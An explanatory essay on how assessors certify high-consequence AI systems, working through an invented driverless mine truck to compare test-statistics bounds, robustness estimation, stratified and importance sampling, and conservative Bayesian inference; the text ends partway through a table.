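# Certifying high-consequence AI systems with sparse test data and imperfect expert knowledge

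## What a certifier must decide, and why tests and knowledge fall short

Certification is a formal decision, by a public authority or an independent assessor, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It matters most for high-consequence systems, whose failure can kill people, do major environmental harm or destroy a critical asset. Examples include flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems and railway signals. Engineers have begun to put machine learning into such systems, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program's behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A certifier normally relies on test results and the knowledge of the engineers who built the system. With a learned system, there are usually too few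 tests to show whether it is safe enough, and the engineers understand it less well than they would a conventional design.

### Who decides, and how a target becomes a number

Certification comes late in the process that the National Academies set out. Engineers first list the hazards, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, devise safeguards and turn these into written requirements. They then build the system and check that it matches its specification (verification) and serves its safety purpose in use (validation). After these checks, some sectors and countries require a formal certificate. The developer assembles the evidence, and the authority or assessor decides whether it is enough.

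Both sides use judgement as well as arithmetic to do this. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large passenger aircraft. Its circular on how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), presents its methods as a supplement to the engineering and operational judgement that any such demonstration depends on. Engineering judgement here means a specialist's assessment of what the evidence implies when no calculation or test settles the question.

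The more severe a failure's effects, the lower the probability a certifier will accept. The FAA accepts an average probability of around 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a failure with major effects, such as a significant loss of safety margin. For a hazardous failure, which might kill a few people, the limit is 10⁻⁷. For a catastrophic failure, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, it is 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion flight hours.

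That last figure has rougher origins than its precision suggests. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, setting standards for Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred distinct ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

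10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of one hundred was assumed for convenience, since adding up every hazard on the aircraft had proved impractical. The FAA keeps the 10⁻⁹ limit because aircraft designed under it and the surrounding rules have been acceptably safe in service. That record supports the rules as a whole but provides little evidence that the limit was derived correctly. A manufacturer also cannot pass by meeting the limit alone, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For certain single failures in the wheel brakes, the FAA does not use probability at all, because the circumstances vary too much for anyone to calculate a frequency. A separate rule instead requires that the failure no more than double the braking distance.

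For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, engineers measure failures per occasion rather than per hour. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective function fails on a randomly chosen occasion that calls for it. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, derives targets for this probability from a tolerable risk. An overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens this interval to about 800 years, and may fail on at most 1 demand in 80. The standard sorts these reduction factors into four safety integrity levels, from level 1 (10 to 100 times) to level 4 (10,000 to 100,000 times).

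A target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands therefore sits at the strict end of level 2. However, Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the same bands as failure probabilities for functions that face at most one demand a year. At that rate, 1 in 1,000 means a failure about once in a thousand years, compared with about once every three years at one demand a day.

Someone must also decide how much risk is tolerable, which depends on what a society will accept. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, on driverless cars. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and in his view even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster, so a tenfold improvement on human drivers would fall well short of what is tolerable. For AI in general, mostly no tolerable level of risk has been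 specified. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found that none of the EU's AI Act, China's rules and the main US risk framework states acceptable risk as a quantity or gives a technical method for checking it.

### An invented case: the mine truck

Suppose the number does exist. In an imaginary case, a mining company wants to run a driverless truck whose braking system uses AI to decide when to stop, and an independent assessor must approve or refuse it. A demand is an occasion on which the truck must brake. The assessor has the following information:

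| Item | What the assessor has |
|---|---|
| Target | Failure on at most 1 in 1,000 demands |
| Staged demands | 1,000, with no failures |
| Engineers' judgement | 90% confident that the system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands |
| Full-scale stopping trials | Ten, with a mean of 38 m and a standard deviation of 3 m |
| Stopping limit | 50 m |
| Fog | No tests at all |

Most of this evidence looks good when each piece is considered alone. The test score is perfect, the engineers think the truck is probably ten times better than it needs to be, and the average stop leaves 12 m to spare. But the staged demands test only whether the truck brakes when it should, the stopping trials measure only how far it travels once it brakes, and none of the tests covers fog. The engineers' 90% expresses their own confidence.

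The ten stopping distances vary, as they would on any truck, because load, road surface and brake temperature change from one stop to the next. Engineers call this random variation between occasions or units aleatory uncertainty. The system also has a definite failure rate in any given kind of fog, but nobody knows what it is. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more information. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) makes much the same distinction and lists limited data and inadequate models among the sources of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a shortage of data as essentially a form of epistemic uncertainty.

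A week of trials in fog would therefore reduce the assessor's ignorance about stops in fog. Another hundred stops in clear air would not reduce the variation between stops, but they would measure it more precisely. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so there is some ignorance even in the 3 m figure.

Some certifiers treat separating the two kinds of uncertainty as a mark of competent work. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) presents a four-step scale that came out of Sandia National Laboratories, a US national-security laboratory, in 2007. The scale was devised for computer simulations, and the paper proposes adapting it to machine learning. On the first step, analysts rely only on judgement. On the second, they carry both kinds of uncertainty through the calculation without distinguishing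 them. On the third, which is for supporting the qualification of high-consequence systems, they separate the two. A simulation that serves as the basis for a certification decision must meet the fourth. The scale assumes that analysts can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which is disputed.

### Two things that people call confidence

The word "confidence" causes trouble of its own here, because engineers and statisticians use it for two different things.

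A confidence bound is a limit computed from test data by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, such as 95%. If many teams each tested the same braking system on a fresh random set of 1,000 demands and computed an upper limit on its failure probability in this way, at least 95% of their limits would lie above the true value in the long run. No team could tell whether its own limit was one of the misses. The 95% describes how often the procedure works. People often misread it as the probability that this particular truck is safe enough.

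The engineers' 90%, by contrast, is about this particular truck. It is a degree of belief, or subjective probability, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes as uncertainty as an assessor perceives it, drawing on statistics, experience and models. The same work calls long-run frequencies insufficient for describing epistemic uncertainty. Subjective probability has the advantage here, because it makes sense to hold a belief about how one truck will do in fog. But another competent team might read the same documents and say 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby also use "confidence" in this sense. For them, being 95% confident in the assurance of a system means putting the chance that it contains faults at 5%.

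The assessor therefore cannot multiply or average the two percentages. To turn test results into a belief about the truck, the assessor needs a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believes before seeing the results. The engineers have supplied only part of one. They have said where they put 90% of their belief, but not how bad the system might be in the other 10%, where fatal failures are most likely.

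### Why a learned system is harder to certify

Testing alone cannot show that even conventional software meets the strictest reliability levels. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about 115,000 years of testing. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex or highly integrated systems because nobody can determine all the states the system can enter. The industry therefore relies on development assurance, in which engineers control each step of development so that a reviewer can trace every requirement through the design to the code. The resulting confidence that the product has few faults compensates for the tests that cannot be run.

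Much of that route does not work for AI. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, gives the fullest account of why.

Conventional assurance assumes a written specification of what the system should do on every input. No such specification exists for a task like spotting a person in a camera image, and Adelard remarks that if engineers could write one, they could probably build the function without AI. Instead they have a broad requirement and a large set of training examples, and the examples end up serving as the specification. The examples always leave gaps because, as the National Academies point out, no one can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser sensor reading. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples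 will get a response between theirs. Adelard doubts that this holds in general. A learned model's output often changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs, so passing two test cases gives little assurance about the cases in between.

A model trained on data also learns the accidental patterns in that data. The National Academies mention an image classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Training also tends to achieve a low overall error rate by allowing more mistakes on unusual inputs, which is a problem for a safety function because dangerous situations are often unusual.

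With ordinary code, a reviewer who suspects such a flaw can inspect the code for it. A trained network has no identifiable part that corresponds to "brake for pedestrians", and Adelard concludes that independent checks of the trained model often amount to testing it from the outside. Mathematical proof is an alternative for small networks, and researchers have used it to verify one for aircraft collision avoidance. Levy and Perl judge the method unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons, and it requires access to the network's internals, which commercial developers seldom give.

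A trained network that has stopped learning will, in principle, fail on the same inputs every time, so its failures are systematic, like those of any software. Since nobody can say which inputs those are, Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. The truck's "1 in 1,000" therefore combines the two kinds of uncertainty, reflecting partly how often bad inputs occur in the mine and partly ignorance about which inputs are bad.

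Updating an AI system can also invalidate its earlier test results. When a programmer corrects a line of conventional code, testers can usually focus on the functions it affects. Retraining a model to fix one error can change its behaviour on every input, and for all but the simplest models no one can predict how, so Adelard expects developers to repeat all the testing after each change. If the truck's engineers retrain the braking system, they can no longer rely on the 1,000 successes from the old version. Yet the National Academies regard continual updating as a requirement for systems that work in open surroundings, where new kinds of vehicle and object keep appearing. Developers can keep their evidence by freezing the model, but the system will then fall behind.

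### Why the assessor cannot simply ask for more tests

More testing would be enough for many products, but it tends to be impractical for high-consequence systems. A realistic trial may wreck the equipment or occupy a site for days, there may be only one or two prototypes, and the hazards that matter most are rare. Acquesta lists sparse and incomplete data among the normal conditions of national-security work, as well as the need to extrapolate beyond the data and rely on specialists when building the model. Simulation fills some of the gap but adds its own epistemic uncertainty, because a model that does well in simulated fog may do worse in real fog, a problem known as sim-to-real shift.

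Even a modest target of 1 in 1,000 is hard to show by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the tests must be a random sample of the conditions of actual service, that the test set-up must reproduce those conditions, and that whoever scores the tests must recognise every failure. Staged demands are rarely a random sample, and the truck's 1,000 are certainly not a sample of a working year at any mine that gets fog.

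The assessor could approve the truck for clear weather only. The conditions in which an approval holds are the system's operational domain, and narrowing that domain is a reasonable way to avoid an uncertainty that no one can resolve. But something must then detect the fog and stop the truck. If another learned component does this, the National Academies warn, it will also make errors, and it will be working from the same murky images.

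### Five ways to decide

Levy and Perl would base the decision on tests. An authority sets the tolerable failure probability, and the developer must show by statistical sampling that an upper bound on the real probability lies below it. Bloomfield and Rushby would also count the engineers' beliefs, using conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable prior compatible with the few beliefs an assessor can justify and updates it on the test results. A third group of methods does not use a single probability. Quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) compares the margin between expected performance and the limit with the uncertainty in that margin, while evidence theory gives a claim a lower and an upper degree of support. Others would have the assessor judge an assurance case, a structured argument with its evidence, by looking for defeaters, which are specific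 reasons to doubt a claim or a step. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how one such method, Assurance 2.0, uses defeaters to deal with uncertainty. The remaining option is to certify the development process and limit what the AI may do with a runtime monitor, a separate component that tracks the AI in use and triggers a safe action when the AI crosses a limit.

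Which of these an assessor should prefer depends on three questions. Can anyone separate random variation from lack of knowledge in practice? How much should the assessor trust a statement like the engineers' 90%? Has anyone shown, for any certification framework, that the systems it passes turn out to be as safe as the certificate claims?

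## Certify on test statistics alone

The simplest approach is to ignore the engineers' 90% and judge the truck by an upper bound computed from its tests, as Levy and Perl propose. Anyone with the test log can repeat the calculation, and a rival laboratory can rerun the tests on the same system and show that the certificate was wrong, all without seeing inside the network. It is much harder to disprove a claim about how carefully the developer worked.

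Leaving out the developer's opinion also removes the developer's optimism. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently unlikely are "so often wrong", and he does not attribute this to bad intent. Honest engineers can overrate a system they have spent years on, but a count of failures does not depend on their opinion of the system.

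At least one inspection and certification company, TÜV AUSTRIA, already makes such tests central to its work. Its scheme, described in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), requires a precise statistical definition of the domain where the system will work, a minimum performance that depends on the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. The company's auditors also look at the development team, the data and the monitoring, but they do not certify a system without the tests.

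### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the truck fails on each demand with the same probability p, whatever happened on the others. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening, and uses it as the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

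With n = 1,000, the bound is 0.0030, or about 1 failure in 330 demands. That is three times the target of 0.001, so the truck does not meet the target even though it had no failures in testing.

There are too few tests to certify the truck, though they don't show that it is unsafe. A truck with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand would complete 1,000 demands without a failure 37% of the time, and somewhat worse trucks would often do so too. To rule them out, the assessor sets p to 0.001 and solves for n, which gives 2,995 demands without a failure. As a shortcut, the number of tests needed is about three divided by the target failure probability.

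If the truck fails once, the assessor needs a more general formula, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is exactly 5%. For one failure the equation is:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound after 1,000 demands | Demands needed to show 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
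| 0 | 0.0030 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 0.0063 | 6,294 |

The assessor has to fix the number of demands in advance. Suppose the plan is 2,995 demands, the truck fails once, and the company asks to continue testing to 4,742. Allowing this would give a truck whose failure probability is exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, raising its probability of getting a certificate from 5% to 7.6%. Each further extension would raise it again.

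Because the rule ignores prior belief, it can also reject good trucks. If the engineers are right and the truck fails on only 1 demand in 10,000, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 demands, in which case the assessor refuses it.

A similar argument, published by the American statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941, works for the ten stopping trials, which measured distances instead of passes and failures. If 5% of all stops would exceed a certain distance, the chance that n stops in a row all stay below it is 0.95ⁿ, which drops under 5% when n reaches 59. So after 59 runs, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the longest stop exceeds at least 95% of all the stops the truck would make. Statisticians call such a value a tolerance limit, and this one holds whatever shape the distribution has. With ten runs, the longest stop covers only 74% of stops at the same confidence.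 Covering 99.9% would take 2,995 runs, the same number as before because the equation is the same.

### Where counting stops being practical

The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure probability allowed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. A single copy on test would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

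They found that testing would take only 1.3 years for a program that handles one input a day in service but can be tested at a tenth of a second per input. They set this exception aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warning that the reliability demanded of the most critical software often lies near or beyond what the state of the art allows. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at level 4, its strictest, while acknowledging that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. At that level, the zero-failure formula requires between 30,000 and 300,000 demands without a failure.

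In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for driverless cars. The death rate on US roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. That distance is three divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it, and their software would have to stay the same throughout.

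Test statistics may still be enough to certify the truck. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest", and 1 failure in 1,000 demands is modest. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, and objects only that the bound is not low enough for systems like avionics. At fifty staged demands a day, the company could run the 1,995 demands the truck still needs in forty days.

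### The two-stage scheme of Levy and Perl

Levy and Perl aim for a much stricter limit than 1 in 1,000. For an emergency braking system, they adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operational hour. No one could verify that rate by waiting for failures, so they measure how close the network comes to failing.

In the first stage, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability and the input domain, which is the range of variation, such as sensor noise, within which the system must keep giving the right answer. Levy and Perl compare the failure probability to a speed limit, where society has accepted the accidents that still happen among drivers who obey it. Regulators and developers set the input domain together because it is more technical. Both become public before testing starts, so the developer cannot choose a convenient limit after seeing the results.

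The second stage uses two programs, RoMA and gRoMA. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) starts from one image that the network classifies correctly. It makes several hundred or several thousand copies with small random changes, none larger than a set amount. The network gives each copy a confidence score for every possible label, and RoMA records the highest score given to a wrong label. If that score passes a threshold, say 60%, the copy counts as a failure. Even if no copy fails, the spread of these scores provides information that the pass results alone do not.

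To use that information, RoMA has to assume a shape for the distribution. It first applies the Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether a set of values could have come from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and gives extra weight to the extremes. If the scores pass, RoMA fits a bell curve and calculates how much of it lies beyond the threshold. In one example, 10,000 altered copies had a mean score of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so the 0.6 threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Levy and Katz put the probability of staying below the threshold at 95.91%, which means about 4% of copies would fail.

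Only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, had normally distributed scores. For the rest, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (xᵏ − 1)/k, or with the logarithm of x when k is zero. Software picks the k that brings the scores closest to a normal distribution, and RoMA transforms the threshold with the same formula. RoMA then repeats the normality test and gives no answer if the scores fail again. It produced an answer for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90.48% in another.

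All of this concerns the surroundings of a single image. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend it to a whole category by running RoMA on a sample of images and averaging the results. They then apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values is likely to stray from the true mean, provided that the values lie within a known range. The chance that the average is too high by more than t is at most:

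exp(−2nt² ÷ range²)

With 100 images per category and a margin t of 5 percentage points, aeroplanes scored 99.91%, and cats and ships each scored 99.52%. The probability of an error larger than the margin was below 0.16% in every category.

These figures are weak when compared with a safety target, because a margin of 5 points is fifty times the truck's entire allowance of 0.1%. The small error probabilities also depend on the range Levy and colleagues chose for the scores. A robustness score can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and with that range the formula allows up to a 61% chance of exceeding the margin. They instead used five standard deviations either side of the mean, calculated from the scores themselves, which relies on the bell-curve assumption that Hoeffding's inequality is supposed to avoid.

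gRoMA runs RoMA only on images that the network already classifies correctly, which may matter more to a certifier. The network in this experiment got 6.3% of its test images wrong before anyone altered them, and none of those errors count against its 99% scores. In the mine, the calculation would exclude any person whom the camera network misses in the original picture. The scores measure how stable the correct answers are, so the assessor would still need to count the original errors.

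I would also not lean on the bell curve as far out as 10⁻⁹.

The threshold would then be six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually little more than three above it. The Anderson-Darling test can check the distribution's shape only where there are scores, so everything further out is extrapolation. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, found RoMA accurate to within 1% on networks small enough for exact counting, but an error of that size would far exceed even the truck's target.

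In Levy and Perl's braking example, the authority divides the 10⁻⁹ limit among three disturbances, which are glare, scratches on the lens and thermal noise in the sensor. Each disturbance is weighted by how often it occurs, with thermal noise at 1 because it is always present, and the weighted failure probabilities must add up to no more than the limit. The developer then runs gRoMA on images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian and obtains a certificate if the upper bound is at or below 10⁻⁹.

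Levy and Perl call the example a "structured proof-of-concept" and give no sample size or measured failure rate. They note that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality. For 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, with scores that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the calculation gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, even if every image gets a perfect score. The truck's target of 0.001 at 95% confidence would require 1.5 million images, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure formula. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding bounds are notoriously conservative and could keep a safe system off the road.

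The units also differ, since RoMA estimates a probability per altered image and the limit is per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and if a failure on any one of them could cause an accident, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The first stage of the scheme holds up best, since an authority could publish a limit and a domain and then check them with the plain binomial bound.

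### When the tests do not resemble the work

The binomial bound has assumptions of its own, and the most fragile is that the tests are a fair sample of what the truck will meet. Suppose that the truck never fails in clear air but fails on 2% of demands in fog. Fog accounts for 10% of demands at the mine, so the true failure rate is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, twice the target. On the test site, however, fog accounts for only 0.5% of demands. The failure rate there is 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, and the chance of a clean run is:

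(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A truck that is twice as dangerous as allowed would pass 1,000 tests without a failure nine times in ten. It would still pass the full 2,995 tests 74% of the time, compared with 0.25% if the test conditions matched those at the mine. On the test site, this truck performs exactly as well as the engineers believe it does, at 1 failure in 10,000. The assessor's actual file contains no fog tests, and without them the fault could not show up however long the testing went on.

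Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can get the same result on every prediction-based check and still behave differently outside the test conditions. Their two models are identical except that one also responds to an input that is always zero during testing, such as a sensor channel that reads zero in clear air but not in fog. They conclude that certifiers must look inside the model. However, the proof shows only that such pairs can exist, and in the sensor example, testing in fog would also reveal the difference.

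A system's own choices can even lead it to the cases its model gets wrong. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied software that looks for the cheapest option that a learned model accepts as safe. They added a safety margin that covered about 90% of randomly chosen inputs but as few as 17% of the options the software selected. Coverage fell because a search for the cheapest acceptable option tends to end at the edge of what the model allows, where an optimistic error does the most harm. Likewise, if the truck's software brakes as late as its model permits, tests on random situations will make it look safer than it is. Thind and colleagues propose another statistical method as the remedy, which is to test the decisions the system really makes. The margins they certified this way stayed within their risk targets on new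 problems.

Dependence between tests is easy to overlook. If the 1,000 staged demands are 100 situations repeated ten times each, and a frozen network responds the same way to each repeat, the assessor has only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound is 0.030 instead of 0.0030. Real repeats differ a little in light and position, so the correct bound lies between these values, but the assessor cannot determine where from the test log.

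Retraining voids the old results, so developers want some credit for testing earlier versions. Software engineers have built reliability growth models for this purpose, which extrapolate from the failure rate after each repair. Butler and Finelli tried one on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. By the model's estimate, reaching 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission would take 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years. The truck's target is much less strict, but a smooth trend through past versions is weak evidence when the next retraining can break it. Reusing the same staged demands after each retraining is no better, since the developer will have tuned the system to them. Schweighofer and colleagues list this kind of leakage between development and test data among the common faults that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors find.

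Finally, somebody has to decide whether each demand was a failure. A truck that stops half a second late may look fine from the side of the track. If the scorers recognise only 80% of failures, the company needs 3,744 clean demands instead of 2,995. Wrongly recording one failure also raises the requirement, to 4,742 demands.

### Choosing the conditions to test

Defenders of test statistics reasonably reply that the assessor should never have accepted the tests in the fog example. If 10% of the work is in fog, 10% of the test demands should be too. This is called stratified testing, and it requires no extra demands. If the company stages 2,695 demands in clear air and 300 in fog, and the truck fails none of them, the bound of 0.001 on the overall failure rate still holds. The truck that fails on 2% of foggy demands would now pass only about 0.2% of the time.

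The failure rate can still be higher in some conditions than it is on average. Three hundred failure-free demands in fog bound the failure rate there at only 1%, ten times the overall target, and people who work near the truck in fog may not care about its yearly average. To show a rate of 0.001 in fog, the company would need 2,995 failure-free demands in those conditions.

Rare-event sampling goes further by deliberately testing too much in dangerous conditions, then correcting for the excess. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, explains a three-step method that one of DNV's researchers developed with a team at Berkeley. First, a statistical model estimates from early tests where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and picks new tests near it. The testers then draw part of their sample from the suspect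 region and the rest from normal operation. Finally, they weight each failure by how common its conditions are in service relative to the tests.

In the truck example, suppose half the tests are run in fog and half in the mine's ordinary mix of conditions. Fog then makes up 55% of the tests instead of 10%, so each failure in fog counts as 0.10 ÷ 0.55 = 0.18 of a failure. Of 1,000 tests, about 550 are in fog and 11 of those fail. The 11 failures count as 2, which gives the true rate of 2 in 1,000. A random sample from the mine would have produced about two failures, and the original test site most likely none. Keeping half the tests on the ordinary mix also protects the assessor who suspected the wrong conditions, because no failure can then count as more than two.

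Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound for such weighted results in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* and test it on two simulated systems. In the first, a car must brake behind another. The supposedly safe combinations of speed and distance came from a model that assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulation allowed only 3 m/s². About 0.8% of the combinations led to a collision, nearly all of them close to the edge of the supposedly safe set, and the new bound approached the true rate much faster than the ordinary binomial bound. In the second, a small drone had to stay within a range of heights. After a million simulated flights, the weighted method gave an upper bound of 0.0138 and the binomial method gave 0.0143, while the true rate was about 0.0137.

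That gain is small, and at the truck's scale it disappears. The bound contains a term that shrinks only as the number of tests grows. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the bound cannot fall below 0.0086 even with no failures, whereas the binomial bound is 0.0030. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take at least 8,600 tests. Oversampling fog in physical trials therefore works well for finding the fault, but poorly for certifying that there is none. It is more useful in simulation, where many tests are easy to run, although, as DNV acknowledges, the result then depends on how well the simulator matches the real system and whether the assumed operating conditions are right.

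If the company instead seeks approval for clear weather only, all 1,000 of its clean demands count towards the 2,995, provided they are a fair sample of clear-weather work.

All these repairs require someone to know that fog matters and how common it is. The 10% might come from the mine's weather records, but people who know trucks and mines have to decide to divide the tests by fog rather than by dust, low sun or wet clay. An assessor who won't accept the engineers' judgment of the failure rate therefore still relies on expert judgment about what to test. TÜV AUSTRIA's experience suggests that deciding this is hard in practice. Schweighofer and colleagues report inadequate definitions of the domain as another common fault, and *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), an earlier paper on the same scheme, describes even advanced developers struggling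 to apply and document its principles.

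## Combine tests and judgement in a cautious Bayesian calculation

Under the statistical rule, the truck is still 1,995 demands short of a certificate, however good the engineers' reasons for trusting it. Bayesian inference lets the assessor give those reasons some weight. Before the tests, the assessor states how likely each possible failure probability p seems. After the tests, the assessor multiplies each of these likelihoods by the chance that a truck with that p would have produced the results, then rescales the products to add up to one. A truck that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, compared with 37% for a truck that fails once in 1,000. Completing 1,000 demands without a failure therefore multiplies the odds that the truck is the safer of these two kinds by about 2.5.

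The first step is the difficult one, because the engineers have stated only one belief but the calculation requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of p from 0 to 1.

### Why the prior's shape matters so much

Analysts often assume a prior from the Beta family, whose curves are defined by two numbers, a and b. This makes updating easy, because n tests without a failure add n to b. The choice of curve hardly matters if the tests include many failures, because the data outweigh it, but with no failures the answer depends largely on the curve.

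Two Beta priors are widely considered neutral. The uniform prior (a and b both 1) treats all values of p as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior (both 0.5) puts more weight near 0 and 1. After the truck's 1,000 demands without a failure, the uniform prior gives 63% confidence that the truck meets its target of 1 failure in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior gives 84%.

Fitting a curve to the engineers' statement is worse. A Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 23,025 puts 90% of its probability at or below 1 in 10,000, as they said. But it also puts the chance that the truck misses its target at about one in ten billion, before anyone has run a test. That figure comes from the shape of the curve, and the engineers never claimed it.

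*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three Beta priors that all have an average failure probability of 1 in 10,000. They give 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system's failure probability is no higher than that. Experts who agree on the average may therefore disagree about the risk.

More experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old record obsolete. The current version's record then never includes such a failure, so a prior chosen for convenience keeps its influence.

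### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets an assessor state only the beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the system.

Suppose the assessor will defend only the statement that p is at most ε with confidence θ. For the truck, ε is 0.0001, θ is 0.9 and the target, b, is 0.001. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in three steps what the worst prior looks like.

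1. Sort the possible trucks into good ones (p up to ε), middling ones (between ε and b) and bad ones (above b). Within each group, some single value of p has the same chance of a clean run as the group's average, so one point can replace the whole group without changing the answer.
2. The assessor has not said how the remaining 10% divides between middling and bad trucks. Middling trucks meet the target, so moving their share to the bad group always lowers the confidence. The worst prior has no middling trucks.
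3. A clean run becomes less likely as p rises. Confidence is therefore lowest when the good trucks are as poor as the statement allows, at ε, and the bad trucks are only just bad, a hair above b. A truck that failed once in ten demands would be no threat to the conclusion, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed it.

Only two points remain, with probability θ at ε and 1 − θ at b. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence in the target that the stated belief allows:

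confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

After the truck's 1,000 clean demands, the good group contributes 0.9 × 0.9048 = 0.8143 and the bad group 0.1 × 0.3677 = 0.0368. The confidence is 0.8143 ÷ 0.8511, or 95.7%. The truck passes, since reaching 95% takes only 830 clean demands.

This 95.7% is a degree of belief for anyone who accepts the engineers' 90%, not a confidence bound, so an assessor who switches to it from the statistical rule changes the standard as well as the method. The calculation also still assumes that the demands are a fair sample, so without fog tests the 95.7% applies to clear weather at most.

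The engineers' confidence makes a large difference to the result:

| Confidence before testing that p is at most 0.0001 | Confidence in the 0.001 target after 1,000 clean demands | Clean demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 830 |
| 80% | 90.8% | 1,731 |
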